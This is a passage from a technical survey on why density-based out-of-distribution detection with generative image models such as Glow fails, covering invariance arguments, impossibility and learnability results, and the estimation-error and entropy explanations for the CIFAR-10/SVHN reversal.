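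The Le Lan and Dinh paper prints $\alpha=1001^{-3}$, even in its published version, but this must be a mistake. White would then have a density of about $10^{-9}$, far below dark grey's, and an image of this size would almost never contain a white pixel. The densities stated later in the paper require $\alpha=1/1001$, which gives the following values.

| Colour | Volume of colour region | Probability | Expected number of pixels | Density | Density after rescaling |
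|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1,000 | 0.9989 | 15,608 | 0.0010 | 0.9989 |
| White | 1 | 0.0010 | 15.6 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Dark grey | 1 | 0.0001 | 1.6 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

A viewer would pick out the white pixels as the anomalies. But white and black have the same density, because black's probability is a thousand times larger and spread over a thousand times the volume. Density scoring and the typicality test both flag only dark grey.

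The last column shows the effect of a simple re-encoding that compresses values from 0 to 10 in each channel into the range from 0 to 1 and lowers higher values by 9. The objects and their probabilities stay the same, but the density of black rises a thousandfold, so any threshold between the black and white densities now flags the white pixels as well as the dark grey ones.

The example is weaker evidence that density gives the wrong answer. Dark grey pixels are ten times rarer than white ones, so flagging them is reasonable if an anomaly is something rare. The viewer disagrees because dark grey looks almost black, and a density contains no information about which colours look alike.

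### Should every invertible map count?

Much of this argument depends on the invariance principle, which proved controversial. According to appliedAI TransferLab's *perfect density models*, a commentary on the paper, reviewers for the machine learning conference ICLR rejected an earlier submission mainly because they did not accept the principle. The commentary also calls the principle too strong and illustrates the problem with a thought experiment.

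Suppose scientists know that the states of a new particle are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except in one short interval where the density is half as high, and they want to find that interval. They can only compare particles in pairs, so for each particle they record the fraction of others with a lower state. That fraction is the cumulative probability, which is uniformly distributed wherever the interval lies, so even infinite data would not help them find it. The measurement is an invertible function of the true state, yet a learner that sees only the measurements can't be expected to identify the same region as one that sees the states.

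Le Lan and Dinh's swapping result leads to a more general objection. Suppose a detector bases its verdicts only on the in-distribution, as expressed in the current coordinates. The map that exchanges $x_{\text{in}}$ and $x_{\text{out}}$ leaves this distribution unchanged, so the detector accepts the same region as before. But the object that was at $x_{\text{in}}$ is now at $x_{\text{out}}$, and the principle requires the same verdict on it, so the detector must treat the two positions alike. Since this applies to every pair of points inside the space, the detector has to flag all of them or none.

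The principle thus excludes every useful detector that learns from in-distribution data alone, including those that don't use density. The analogy with classification fails here because a classifier can meet the requirement by using labels, which stay attached to the objects when their description changes. A detector needs comparable information, such as examples of outliers or a second density to compare with the first. Le Lan and Dinh reach a similar practical conclusion, that detection requires explicit prior knowledge, and their principle is more useful as an argument for that conclusion than as a standard for judging detectors.

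Some invertible maps are also more relevant than others. The maps in the proofs depend on the true density, and the map in the swapping result also depends on the two points it exchanges. No camera applies such a map, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely design inputs to defeat a density-based detector. They point to choices whose effects nobody has fully worked out, such as the colour response of film and sensors, high-dynamic-range processing and the downsampling that produced the small images in CIFAR-10 and SVHN. (Downsampling discards information, so it isn't invertible, but it still affects the density.) A more modest principle would require a detector to give stable results across formats that engineers treat as interchangeable, or require its designers to justify the format they chose.

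The problem also arises naturally in physics, where researchers can describe the same event by different measured quantities. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) shows that a fixed density cutoff selects different events depending on that choice. Flagging a fixed share of events removes the dependence on units, but not on nonlinear changes of coordinates, which alter the order of the events by density. A ratio of two densities is unaffected because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same determinant, which cancels. According to the paper, a sensible choice of coordinates may still help in practice, because the methods have to learn the ratio from data.

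The argument is harder to apply to digital images. Relabelling the 256 brightness levels one-to-one leaves each image's probability unchanged, because discrete probabilities, unlike densities, do not depend on volume. Le Lan and Dinh concede that their construction does not apply directly to discrete inputs. PixelCNN assigns probabilities to discrete images and shows the same reversal as Glow, so the choice of continuous coordinates cannot be the whole explanation. Le Lan and Dinh reply that someone still had to choose the levels. If a file stored light intensity directly, the darkest 1% of the intensity range would get about 3 levels. On the usual nonlinear scale it gets about 32, so each dark level is on average about a tenth as probable. The probabilities therefore still depend on the representation, which is set when the camera or software rounds the values.

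appliedAI TransferLab lists three assumptions that make density scoring reasonable: anomalies are rare, they overlap little with normal data, and they are not concentrated in a small part of the space. The third extends Bishop's implicit assumption of a uniform out-distribution. Whether it holds depends on the coordinates, since an invertible map can spread out a concentrated group of anomalies or concentrate a diffuse one. House numbers probably don't satisfy it in pixel space, because they resemble one another far more than images drawn uniformly from that space would.

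### No score detects every out-distribution

Zhang and colleagues keep the representation fixed and let the out-distribution vary. They treat detection as a statistical test on one input. The detector knows the in-distribution $P$ exactly, computes a score $\varphi(x)$ and flags the input if the score falls in a rejection region. They prove that for any score there is a distribution $Q$, different from $P$, on which the detector does no better than guessing. The score can be any function of the input, so the result covers density, typicality and classifier outputs.

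The proof splits drawing an input from $P$ into two steps, drawing a score from its distribution under $P$ and then drawing an input from those with that score. $Q$ keeps the first step and changes the second. Among the inputs that share a score, the proof chooses a subset $S$ that has some but not all of the probability, multiplies its probability by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and rescales so that the total is one again. For example, if $S$ had half the probability and $\lambda=\tfrac12$, it now has a third. Doing this for a range of scores that has positive probability makes $Q$ differ from $P$.

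The scores have the same distribution under $P$ and $Q$. Any rejection region defined on the scores therefore flags the same share of inputs from each, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

The theorem assumes that some different inputs have the same score. This holds for density in continuous space, where whole surfaces of points have the same density. A discrete model could in principle give every image a different probability, and the exact construction would then fail. But regrouping images with nearly equal scores would still bring the AUROC very close to 0.5.

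For an example with density as the score, let $P$ be a standard Gaussian in two dimensions. A sample from $Q$ is a point $(x_1,x_2)$ drawn from $P$, with the sign of $x_2$ flipped if the two coordinates have opposite signs. Every sample from $Q$ therefore lies in the upper-right or lower-left quarter of the plane. The flip does not change the point's distance from the origin, so it does not change the density under $P$. Density scores therefore have the same distribution under $P$ and $Q$ and cannot be used to distinguish them, even though half the plane is empty under $Q$.

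A different score can detect $Q$ by flagging points whose coordinates have the same sign. It flags every point from $Q$ and half of the points from $P$, for an AUROC of 0.75. Let $Q'$ be the mirror image of $Q$, with all its points in the other two quarters. On $Q'$, the same score has an AUROC of only 0.25. This trade-off is unavoidable. An equal mixture of $Q$ and $Q'$ is $P$ itself, and any score has an AUROC of 0.5 when both groups come from $P$. The AUROC on an equal mixture is the average of the AUROCs on its two parts, so any gain above 0.5 on $Q$ means an equal loss on $Q'$. The same holds whenever we divide an in-distribution into two halves of equal probability and treat each as an out-distribution.

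The restriction to single inputs matters because a batch of ten would make $Q$ quite easy to detect. Ten independent draws from $P$ all have coordinates of matching sign with probability $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand.

One can fairly object that $Q$ is a strange out-distribution, because $P$ could also have produced any point that $Q$ produces, and few people would call a point anomalous merely because it falls in the upper-right quarter. But this objection excludes some out-distributions, which is what Zhang and colleagues say researchers must do. A claim that one score is better than another means little until researchers specify which out-distributions they are considering.

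### What the proofs leave open about house numbers

Le Lan and Dinh's results undermine the general claim that a perfect density model guarantees detection. To defend density scoring, one has to explain why low density in a particular representation should indicate an anomaly. Under Zhang and colleagues' theorem, one also has to specify a family of out-distributions. Meeting one requirement doesn't meet the other, because a detector with an excellent representation can still miss some out-distributions, and precisely specified out-distributions can still have high density in the chosen coordinates.

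Neither proof shows that SVHN images have high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution. The experiments all used pixel values, and the existence of other representations does not change the true density in that one. Le Lan and Dinh suggest that unstated assumptions about representation may explain the failures more simply than model error does. That is possible, but their propositions show only that such a failure can occur in some coordinates, not that pixel values are such coordinates for this pair of datasets. Zhang and colleagues also note that an invertible map cannot move a point into the support from outside it, so the re-ranking argument does not apply if the two datasets have disjoint supports.

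### Learning a detector from samples

Both proofs assume that the detector has access to the true distribution. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) instead studies what a detector can learn from samples of that distribution. Fang uses the probably approximately correct (PAC) framework, in which a learner must come close to the best possible error with high probability. Fang derives a necessary condition for learnability and uses it to prove that detection cannot be learned in several scenarios. However, some conditions behind these impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and Fang also characterises practical scenarios in which detection is learnable.

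Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extend an earlier version of this theory that Fang and colleagues published in 2022. The learner sees only in-distribution samples and returns a region of inputs to accept. If a share $\alpha$ of future inputs will be OOD, its risk is

$$(1-\alpha)\Pr(\text{false alarm})+\alpha\Pr(\text{missed OOD input}).$$

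The learner is given the set of possible pairs of in- and out-distributions, but not the actual pair. Detection is uniformly learnable if one sample size is enough for every possible pair. It is non-uniformly learnable if the learner always stops eventually with a good answer but may need far more samples for some pairs than for others. The table summarises the results proved for distributions in several dimensions.

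| What the learner may assume | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports separated by more than a known distance $\tau$ | Yes | Yes, if the in-distribution support has bounded size |
| Disjoint supports and a limit on how sharply one of the densities can vary | Yes | Yes, if the in-distribution support has bounded size |
| Disjoint supports, convex in-distribution support | No | No |
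| The same, and the in-distribution has a density | Yes | No |

The first row is relevant to the dispute because the true density would separate disjoint distributions perfectly. But Garov and Chaudhuri prove that disjointness alone is not enough to learn such a detector, no matter how many samples one collects. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many in-distributions, and an input that one of them could produce may be OOD under another. A learner that never accepts a possible OOD input must therefore reject nearly everything. For all pairs of in-distribution and OOD distribution, no single rule can keep its expected risk below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is 0.25 if half of the inputs are OOD.

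Restricting the detector to very simple rules does not solve the problem. Fang and colleagues had conjectured that detection would be uniformly learnable if a perfect rule exists and the available rules are simple enough for ordinary supervised learning. Garov and Chaudhuri disprove this with a family of rules, each of which accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. The usual measure of a family's complexity is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. This family is one of the simplest, with a VC dimension of 1, but a finite in-distribution sample still leaves infinitely many candidates for the excluded number.

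A known gap $\tau$ between the supports makes the task learnable. No OOD input can lie within $\tau$ of a training sample, so the learner can safely accept a ball of radius $\tau$ around each one. With enough samples, the balls cover nearly all the in-distribution probability. But in 3,072 dimensions, doubling a ball's radius multiplies its volume by about $10^{925}$, so covering a region only twice as wide as one ball could take impossibly many images unless the data occupy a much thinner set.

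The assumption that most directly supports density scoring limits how sharply a density can vary. Garov and Chaudhuri require a Hölder condition, $|p(x)-p(y)|\le C\|x-y\|^{\gamma}$, with known constants $C$ and $\gamma$. An in-distribution density that satisfies this condition must fall gradually to zero at the edge of its support. The learner can then estimate the density and accept the regions where it is high enough. This is Bishop's method with a guarantee, but the guarantee requires the density estimate to be accurate even in regions where in-distribution samples are rare.

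Given these results, the error account could be right that the true density would separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN, even if no amount of additional data were enough to learn that density well without further assumptions. Which assumptions help depends on the representation. A continuous map with a continuous inverse keeps disjoint supports disjoint, but it can shrink the distance between them, make a smooth density vary sharply, or make a convex support nonconvex. Disjointness is the only assumption in the table that every such map preserves, and it is not enough on its own to learn a detector.

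## The case for estimation error, 2021

The main argument that the models are at fault is also based on disjoint supports, which Garov and Chaudhuri later showed are not enough to learn a detector. Zhang and colleagues made the argument in 2021, in the same paper as their proof that no score detects every out-distribution. They concluded that house numbers have high density only under the models, partly because of what they think CIFAR-10 could contain and partly because a high true density seemed to have implausible consequences.

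### From disjoint supports to a faulty model

The direct argument has four steps:

1. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even in infinitely many attempts.
2. Any image with a probability above zero would eventually turn up, so every house number has a probability of zero. The supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN are therefore disjoint.
3. The true density is zero on house numbers and positive on CIFAR-10 images, so density scoring with the true density would separate them perfectly.
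4. Glow and PixelCNN++ give house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, so these models are badly wrong about house numbers.

For digital images, the last three steps follow from the first, and the same reasoning applies to clothing and handwritten digits. The argument therefore depends on the first step, which Zhang and colleagues call reasonable but untestable. If none of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images is a house number, we can be fairly confident that house numbers make up less than about 0.006% of the distribution, but not that they are absent from it.

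### What overlapping supports would imply

Zhang and colleagues also argue indirectly, by deriving two consequences of assuming that the supports overlap.

One possible explanation is that the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data overlap. If the same image could come from either distribution, any detector that sees only the image must sometimes be wrong. Zhang and colleagues find such overlap implausible for datasets as different as CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

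Their proposition needs a condition that its proof leaves out. The standard Gaussian in two dimensions and their own out-distribution that lies entirely on a diagonal line form a counterexample. Every point on the line is in the Gaussian's support, but the Gaussian produces a point on the line with probability zero, so a test that flags the line never makes a mistake. The proposition holds when both distributions are discrete, as with digital images, or when both have densities.

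A more serious weakness is that the unavoidable error can be tiny. If in-distribution and OOD inputs are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

$$\tfrac12\sum_x \min\{p(x),\,q(x)\},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the two distributions' probabilities, with an integral in place of the sum for densities. In the earlier example of nested Gaussians in 3,072 dimensions, the supports overlap everywhere, yet this error rate is below $10^{-148}$. No experiment could distinguish such an error rate from zero. The ease with which people and classifiers tell house numbers from animals is therefore no evidence against overlap.

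The other consequence is that a wrong model could detect better than the true distribution. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests. Suppose we know both $p$ and $q$, and let $A$ be the set of inputs with $q(x)>k\,p(x)$ for some number $k\ge0$. The lemma states that no other set catches more OOD inputs without also causing more false alarms. To see why, compare $A$ with any other set $B$:

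$$\sum_x\big(\mathbf 1_A(x)-\mathbf 1_B(x)\big)\big(q(x)-k\,p(x)\big)\ \ge\ 0.$$

No term in this sum is negative. Where $q>kp$, the first bracket is 0 or 1 and the second is positive. Elsewhere, the first is 0 or −1 and the second is at most zero. Rearranging gives $Q(A)-Q(B)\ge k\,(P(A)-P(B))$, so if $B$ causes no more false alarms than $A$, it detects no more OOD inputs. This holds for every $k$, so ranking inputs by the ratio $p/q$ gives the highest possible AUROC.

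Zhang and colleagues then define a model by

$$p_\theta(x)=\frac1C\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},\qquad C=\sum_x\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

assuming that $q$ is positive everywhere and that $C$ is finite. Density scoring with this model is the same as ranking by the ratio, so it is at least as good as density scoring with $p$. They claim that it is strictly better whenever $p_\theta$ differs from $p$, but this is slightly too strong. If $P$ is a standard Gaussian and $Q$ has the same mean and a variance of 4, then $p_\theta$ is a Gaussian with variance 4/3. It differs from $p$ but ranks every point in the same order. A strict improvement requires a different ranking.

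*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which a worse density model detects OOD points better. The in-distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the out-distribution has mean 2 and the same variance, and the model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and an adjustable mean. With the true mean of 0, density scoring has an AUROC of 0.855, because it accepts OOD points near 0 and flags in-distribution points far to the left. Moving the model's mean to −1 worsens the fit by half a nat but raises the AUROC to 0.919. As the mean moves towards minus infinity, the AUROC approaches its maximum of 0.921, while the model's divergence from the true distribution grows without limit.

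If the supports of the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data overlap, a wrong model can be a better detector than the true density, which is impossible if the supports are disjoint. Zhang and colleagues treat this consequence as a reason to doubt that the supports overlap, but it is a weak reason. Supporters of the task-definition account would expect some other ranking to do better than the true density. The result counts against them only if there is independent reason to think that the true density should be the best detector.

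### A Glow model as the true distribution

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the second consequence with images by treating a pretrained Glow as the true distribution. They trained a smaller copy on its samples, with 8 coupling layers in each of its three blocks instead of the original's 32, and kept 10,000 further samples for evaluation. They stopped training after 50 epochs so that the copy would be clearly wrong. The out-distribution was CelebA's faces.

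| Model | Bits per dimension on samples from the "true" Glow | AUROC against CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| "True" Glow | 3.45 | 0.96 |
| Partly trained copy | 3.67 | 0.98 |

The copy needs about 680 more bits to encode an average sample, yet it is the better detector. Both sets of images became less likely under the copy, but the likelihood of the faces fell further, which moved the two groups apart.

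The improvement is small, and the experiment covers only one pair of models and one out-distribution, on which density scoring already worked well. A flow based on Gaussian noise also has positive density on every possible image, so the overlap comes from the choice of "truth" and not from CIFAR-10.

That choice does, however, give a counterexample to the first step of the direct argument. If the pretrained Glow behaves like the others in this literature, it gives house numbers (SVHN) a higher density than its own samples but practically never generates one. Someone who saw only the samples might well conclude, wrongly, that house numbers could never occur, and density scoring would fail on SVHN even with the true density. The real CIFAR-10 distribution may not resemble Glow in this respect, but the absence of house numbers from any feasible number of samples can't rule out that it does.

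### One million items and ten thousand others

If the models are so wrong about house numbers, it may seem surprising that they model CIFAR-10 well and generate plausible images. Zhang and colleagues answer with a counting example. Let the true distribution $P$ give equal probability, $10^{-6}$, to each of one million items. Let the out-distribution $Q$ consist of 10,000 other items, so that the supports are disjoint. A model takes a total probability of 0.01 from the million items and spreads it evenly over the 10,000:

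- each in-distribution item now has probability $0.99/10^{6}=0.99\times10^{-6}$;
- each OOD item has probability $0.01/10^{4}=10^{-6}$.

Every OOD item is now slightly more probable than every in-distribution item. They would be equally probable if the misplaced probability were 0.0099. The AUROC of density scoring falls from 1 under the true distribution to 0 under the model, but the average log-likelihood of held-out data falls by only $-\log 0.99\approx0.01$ nats, from about −13.816 to −13.826.

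The model's error is smaller when there are fewer OOD items. In each row of the table, the model misplaces just enough probability to give every OOD item a probability of $10^{-6}$.

| Number of OOD items | Misplaced probability | Loss in held-out log-likelihood (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0010 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

For images, the numbers are far more extreme. Zhang and colleagues point to solid-colour images, in which the first pixel determines all the others. Only $256^3$ (about 17 million) of the $256^{3072}$ possible images of CIFAR-10's size are solid colours. Mid-grey scores 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 Glow described earlier. If every solid colour had the same score, their total probability under the model would still be less than $10^{-537}$.

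A similar estimate is possible for house numbers. Take any model of CIFAR-10 and mix in the Glow trained on SVHN with a small weight $\varepsilon$. That Glow averages 2.057 bits per dimension on house numbers, so under the mixture they average at most

$$2.057+\frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{3072}.$$

A weight of $10^{-307}$ is enough to bring this to 2.389, the average that the CIFAR-10 Glow assigns to SVHN. The mixture would practically never generate a house number, and its held-out likelihood on CIFAR-10 would be the same to hundreds of decimal places.

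The usual way of choosing models would not reveal such a mistake. Song and colleagues point out that researchers often select models by their log-likelihood on a validation set from the training distribution, which contains no OOD inputs.

The counting also helps explain which images a model can overrate. Probabilities must sum to one, so a model can give unduly high probability only to a relatively small set of images. Zhang and colleagues argue that there are many more ways to arrange pixels in a textured pattern than in a smooth one. This fits the high likelihoods of smooth digits and house numbers, and the very low likelihoods of random pixels. An error on a small set takes up little probability, but that doesn't explain why training produces the error. The explanation has to come from the networks, for example from their tendency to predict pixels from their neighbours.

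### What CIFAR-10 could contain

The mixture calculation also applies to the true distribution, which creates a difficulty for the error account. Suppose the process that produced CIFAR-10 would include an image like those in SVHN with probability $\varepsilon$. The formula then gives an upper bound on the average bits per dimension of SVHN images under the true distribution. The bound is 2.07 if $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, and still only 2.17 if $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-100}$. Unless the entropy of CIFAR-10 is below this bound, SVHN images have a higher true likelihood on average than CIFAR-10 images. Glow's 3.46 bits per dimension is only an upper limit on that entropy, so the real value could be lower. But the result shows that the first step of the argument needs more than SVHN-like images almost never occurring. Their probability must be exactly zero, or so small that no one has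 any intuitions about it.

Whether the probability is zero depends on what "the CIFAR-10 distribution" means. It can't mean the training images alone, since the CIFAR-10 test images would then have zero probability too.

The CIFAR-10 distribution could mean the process by which people gathered and labelled the pictures. The images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, and people checked that each belonged to one of ten classes. People make mistakes, and a close-up of the number painted on a truck could be a legitimate picture of a truck. On this reading, it is hard to believe that images resembling house numbers have a probability of exactly zero, or even as low as $10^{-100}$.

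It could also mean an idealised distribution that contains only clear pictures of the ten kinds of object. House numbers then have zero probability by definition, and a model that gives them high likelihood is wrong about this distribution. This is a sensible description of what a user wants from a detector, but it relies on a person's idea of what belongs in the dataset, and the 50,000 images alone do not determine the boundary. The estimation-error account is easier to defend on this reading, though more samples may not be able to correct the error.

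If all the out-distributions of interest are disjoint from the training distribution, a detector does not need to estimate a density. Zhang and colleagues note that only the boundary of the support would then matter, and that methods such as one-class support vector machines try to learn a boundary directly. Learning the boundary still requires assuming something about how far the support extends beyond the training images.

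### Noise and the edge of the support

Le Lan and Dinh first presented their argument about coordinates in a 2020 workshop paper. Zhang and colleagues correctly reply that points outside the support stay outside under any invertible change of coordinates. This does not contradict Le Lan and Dinh's propositions, which assume a density that is positive everywhere.

In the journal version, published in December 2021, Le Lan and Dinh questioned the idea of disjoint supports, objecting that adding slight Gaussian noise makes any two supports overlap.

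Overlap of this kind need not spoil detection, and one can estimate how much noise is harmless. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of the $D=3072$ pixel values, and a house number lies at a distance $r$ from the nearest image in the original CIFAR-10 support. The density of noisy CIFAR-10 images at that house number is at most

$$(2\pi\sigma^2)^{-D/2}\,e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

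At a noisy version of a CIFAR-10 image $u$, the density is typically at least

$$P(u)\,(2\pi\sigma^2)^{-D/2}\,e^{-D/2}.$$

Glow's average of 3.46 bits per dimension implies that $-\log P(u)$ averages no more than about 7,400 nats. The noisy CIFAR-10 images therefore have the higher average log-density if $r^2/2\sigma^2$ exceeds roughly 8,900, that is, if $r/\sqrt D$ exceeds about $2.4\sigma$. With noise of one brightness level out of 256, a house number would have to differ from every possible CIFAR-10 image by a root-mean-square average of more than 2.4 levels per value, which is a very small difference. If CIFAR-10 contains nothing like a house number, scoring by the true density can therefore still work with slight noise. The possibility that CIFAR-10 includes a rare genuine house number is a more serious problem, because $r$ would then be close to zero.

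Storing images with 8 bits per value does not restore strict disjointness, because adding Gaussian noise and rounding the result gives every possible image a positive probability. Camera sensor noise could, in principle, have the same effect.

Researchers usually train flows with a different kind of noise, uniform over a single brightness level, which spreads each digital image over its own small cube in pixel space. The cubes for different images do not overlap, and the true density inside each one equals the probability of the original image. If CIFAR-10 and SVHN have no digital images in common, they remain disjoint after this noise is added.

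### Later verdicts

Researchers still disagree about the conclusion. *Resultant* describes the ultimate reason for the failures as unresolved. It says more accurate likelihoods would help, but notes that even advanced diffusion models have shown limited detection performance. It attributes the failures partly to differences between the datasets. In 2026, *The Signal in the Noise* still lists estimation error alongside two rival explanations.

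In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik (2022) take the opposite view from Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (a different Zhang). They list the belief that OOD data should have lower density as a falsehood and describe the reversal as expected. Their example, like the earlier one, puts a narrow Gaussian inside a wide one. For real images, they rely on the claim that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, but similar pixel means and a smaller variance cannot show whether images from one dataset could occur in the other.

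They also warn against confusing a lack of samples with low density, and point to the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian. This is a good objection to inferring zero density from the absence of house numbers in a dataset, but it does not refute Zhang and colleagues' stated premise that infinitely many draws from CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number. Infinitely many draws from the Gaussian would reach a small ball around its centre, because that ball has positive probability.

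Both papers use the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Zhang and Wischik infer from it that a detector should always compare two distributions, and they reach the same result with Bayes' rule. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs is OOD, then

$$\Pr(\text{OOD}\mid x)=\frac{\alpha\,q(x)}{\alpha\,q(x)+(1-\alpha)\,p(x)}.$$

The same value of $p(x)$ can go with a high or a low probability of being OOD, depending on $q(x)$. Li and colleagues therefore argue that a density model's estimate of $p(x)$ gives, in general, no information about the probability that $x$ came from another distribution, which is what detection requires. The exception is an input with $p(x)=0$ that the out-distribution can produce, for which the formula gives a probability of 1 whatever the value of $q(x)$. Under the estimation-error account, every house-number image is such an input.

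Li and colleagues also have experimental evidence that a better density model can be a worse detector. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians, with one component per class, to the internal features that a ResNet-50 image classifier computes for ImageNet photographs. They then replaced the fitted covariance matrices step by step with the identity matrix, which worsened the fit to in-distribution data but improved OOD detection at every step. Among RealNVP flows of different sizes trained on CelebA, those that assigned higher likelihood to faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. The training loss of a Diffusion Transformer, a more recent generative model, also failed to detect OOD images.

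They see these results as a conflict between modelling $p(x)$ well and detecting OOD inputs. The mixture experiment is the best evidence for this, but it concerns a classifier's features, which may overlap much more than the images themselves do. Even with ViT-G/14, the largest network they tested, a linear classifier trained on both ImageNet and similar photographs from other classes still had an error (one minus the AUROC) of over 5%. The RealNVP result fits either account. In the counting example, two models can differ by 0.01 nats on held-out data while one has an AUROC of 1 and the other an AUROC of 0, so someone who blames estimation error would not expect a flow's likelihood on faces to predict how well it detects anything else.

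## Entropy, volume and dimension as explanations, from 2021

The counting example shows that a model can overrate a small group of inputs with almost no loss in likelihood, but it does not explain why the overrated images are usually simple. In *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) proposed that this happens because a dataset's average likelihood depends on both how varied its images are and how well the model fits them.

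### Average likelihood and entropy

The entropy of a distribution is the average number of bits that the best possible code needs for one draw from it. Let $q$ be the out-distribution. Adding and subtracting $\log q(x)$ inside the average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta(x)]=\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(x)]-\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\right]=-H(q)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

This is the identity behind maximum likelihood training, applied to a dataset other than the training set. The divergence measures how badly the model fits the out-distribution. The entropy has nothing to do with the model. A low-entropy dataset can therefore score high while being far from the model, and the average ranking reverses whenever

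$$H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)<H(p^*)+\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|\,p_\theta).$$

The nested Gaussians in 3,072 dimensions show how this works with a perfect model. The narrow distribution, with a variance of 0.25, is a very poor match for the wide one, since the divergence between them is 977 nats. But its entropy is 2,129 nats lower. Subtracting the divergence from this entropy gap leaves 1,152 nats, which is the advantage in log-density found earlier.

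Even when OOD images score higher on average, most individual ones might not. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often they do. If $\mu$ is the average advantage of an OOD input over an in-distribution one, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that advantage across random pairs, the OOD input scores higher with probability at least $1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$. For the nested Gaussians this bound is 99.9%. For photographs it is much weaker. Glow's AUROC of about 0.08 on SVHN means that the house numbers score higher in about 92% of pairs. If the differences are roughly Gaussian, $\mu$ is only about 1.4 times $\sigma$, and the inequality guarantees a higher OOD score in only about half of the pairs.

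The decomposition also explains how an out-distribution can pass the typicality test. A lower entropy can offset a larger divergence and make the average likelihood match that of the training images.

The decomposition is an identity, so it can't be wrong as an account of what happens inside Glow. But low entropy alone would not make a perfect model fail too. The divergence of $q$ from the true distribution must also be smaller than the difference in entropy, and nobody has measured that divergence for photographs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem assume that the two distributions have the same support. They acknowledge that if the supports were disjoint, the divergence would be infinite and a perfect model would give the OOD images an average log-likelihood of minus infinity. They concede that poor fit may be part of the problem, since real models give nothing like that.

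### How much probability the model gives to house numbers

The unpublished calculation below uses the 2018 averages to roughly estimate Glow's divergence from SVHN and the total probability that Glow assigns to house numbers.

The Glow trained on SVHN averages 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images. That figure is the entropy of SVHN plus a divergence that can't be negative, so the entropy is at most 2.057. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 averages 2.389 on the same images. Its divergence from SVHN is therefore at least

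$$2.389-2.057=0.332\ \text{bits per dimension},$$

or about 1,020 bits per image. By comparison, CIFAR-10 images under their own Glow need 1.407 bits per dimension more than house numbers under theirs. Scoring house numbers with the wrong model cancels less than a quarter of that advantage.

If likelihood varies little across SVHN, the distribution behaves like a list of at most $2^{2.057\times3072}$ equally probable images. The CIFAR-10 model gives each one a probability of about $2^{-2.389\times3072}$, so their total probability under that model is roughly $2^{-1020}$, or $10^{-307}$, which matches the mixture weight calculated earlier.

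The assumption of even likelihoods is stronger than necessary, because only the gap between the two models' scores needs to be steady. Consider the set of all images that are at least $2^t$ times as probable under the SVHN model as under the CIFAR-10 model. Its total probability is at most 1 under the SVHN model, so it is at most $2^{-t}$ under the CIFAR-10 model. Even a house number with a gap of 500 bits therefore belongs to a set with a total probability below $10^{-150}$ under the CIFAR-10 model.

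As with the mixture, neither samples nor held-out likelihood could show whether such a small probability is an error. Glow's density on SVHN-like images is about right if their true probability is $10^{-307}$, but far too high if it is zero.

The two accounts can still be compared on this scale. If the two Glow averages were the true entropies, the true density would be lower for the average house number than for the average CIFAR-10 image only if SVHN-like images had a total probability below about $10^{-1300}$. A lower entropy for CIFAR-10 would raise that limit.

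### High density in a small volume

Kamkari and colleagues explain geometrically how high density and negligible probability can occur together. Their explanation relies on local intrinsic dimension (LID), the number of independent directions in which one can move from a point while staying where the density is high. LID is one on a curve and two on a surface. They argue that simple images, such as digits on a black background, lie on sets of lower dimension than complex images do.

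Their illustration is a model in three dimensions with two clusters. The main cluster is a flat disc, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in two directions and a tiny $\varepsilon$ in the third. The other is a needle, with $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two, and it holds only a small share $\delta$ of the probability. The density at its centre exceeds that at the disc's centre by a factor of about

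$$\delta\,\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\sigma=1$, $\varepsilon=10^{-9}$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$, the needle's density is a thousand times higher than the disc's, but only one sample in a million comes from the needle. Each additional direction in which the needle is narrow and the disc is wide multiplies the density ratio by $\sigma/\varepsilon$. A hundred such directions, with the needle a thousand times narrower than the disc in each, would multiply the ratio by $10^{300}$, enough to offset almost all of the tiny probability calculated for house numbers.

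This also explains the asymmetry between datasets. Images of clothing are more varied than digits and occupy a larger volume, so a model trained on digits could give them high density only by assigning them a lot of probability, and it would then start to generate clothing. A model trained on clothing can give digits high density with very little probability because they occupy a small volume.

To use this for detection, one needs the LID of a single test image under the model. Methods that count nearby data points don't work, since the model generates no samples near an OOD image. Kamkari and colleagues therefore read it from the model itself:

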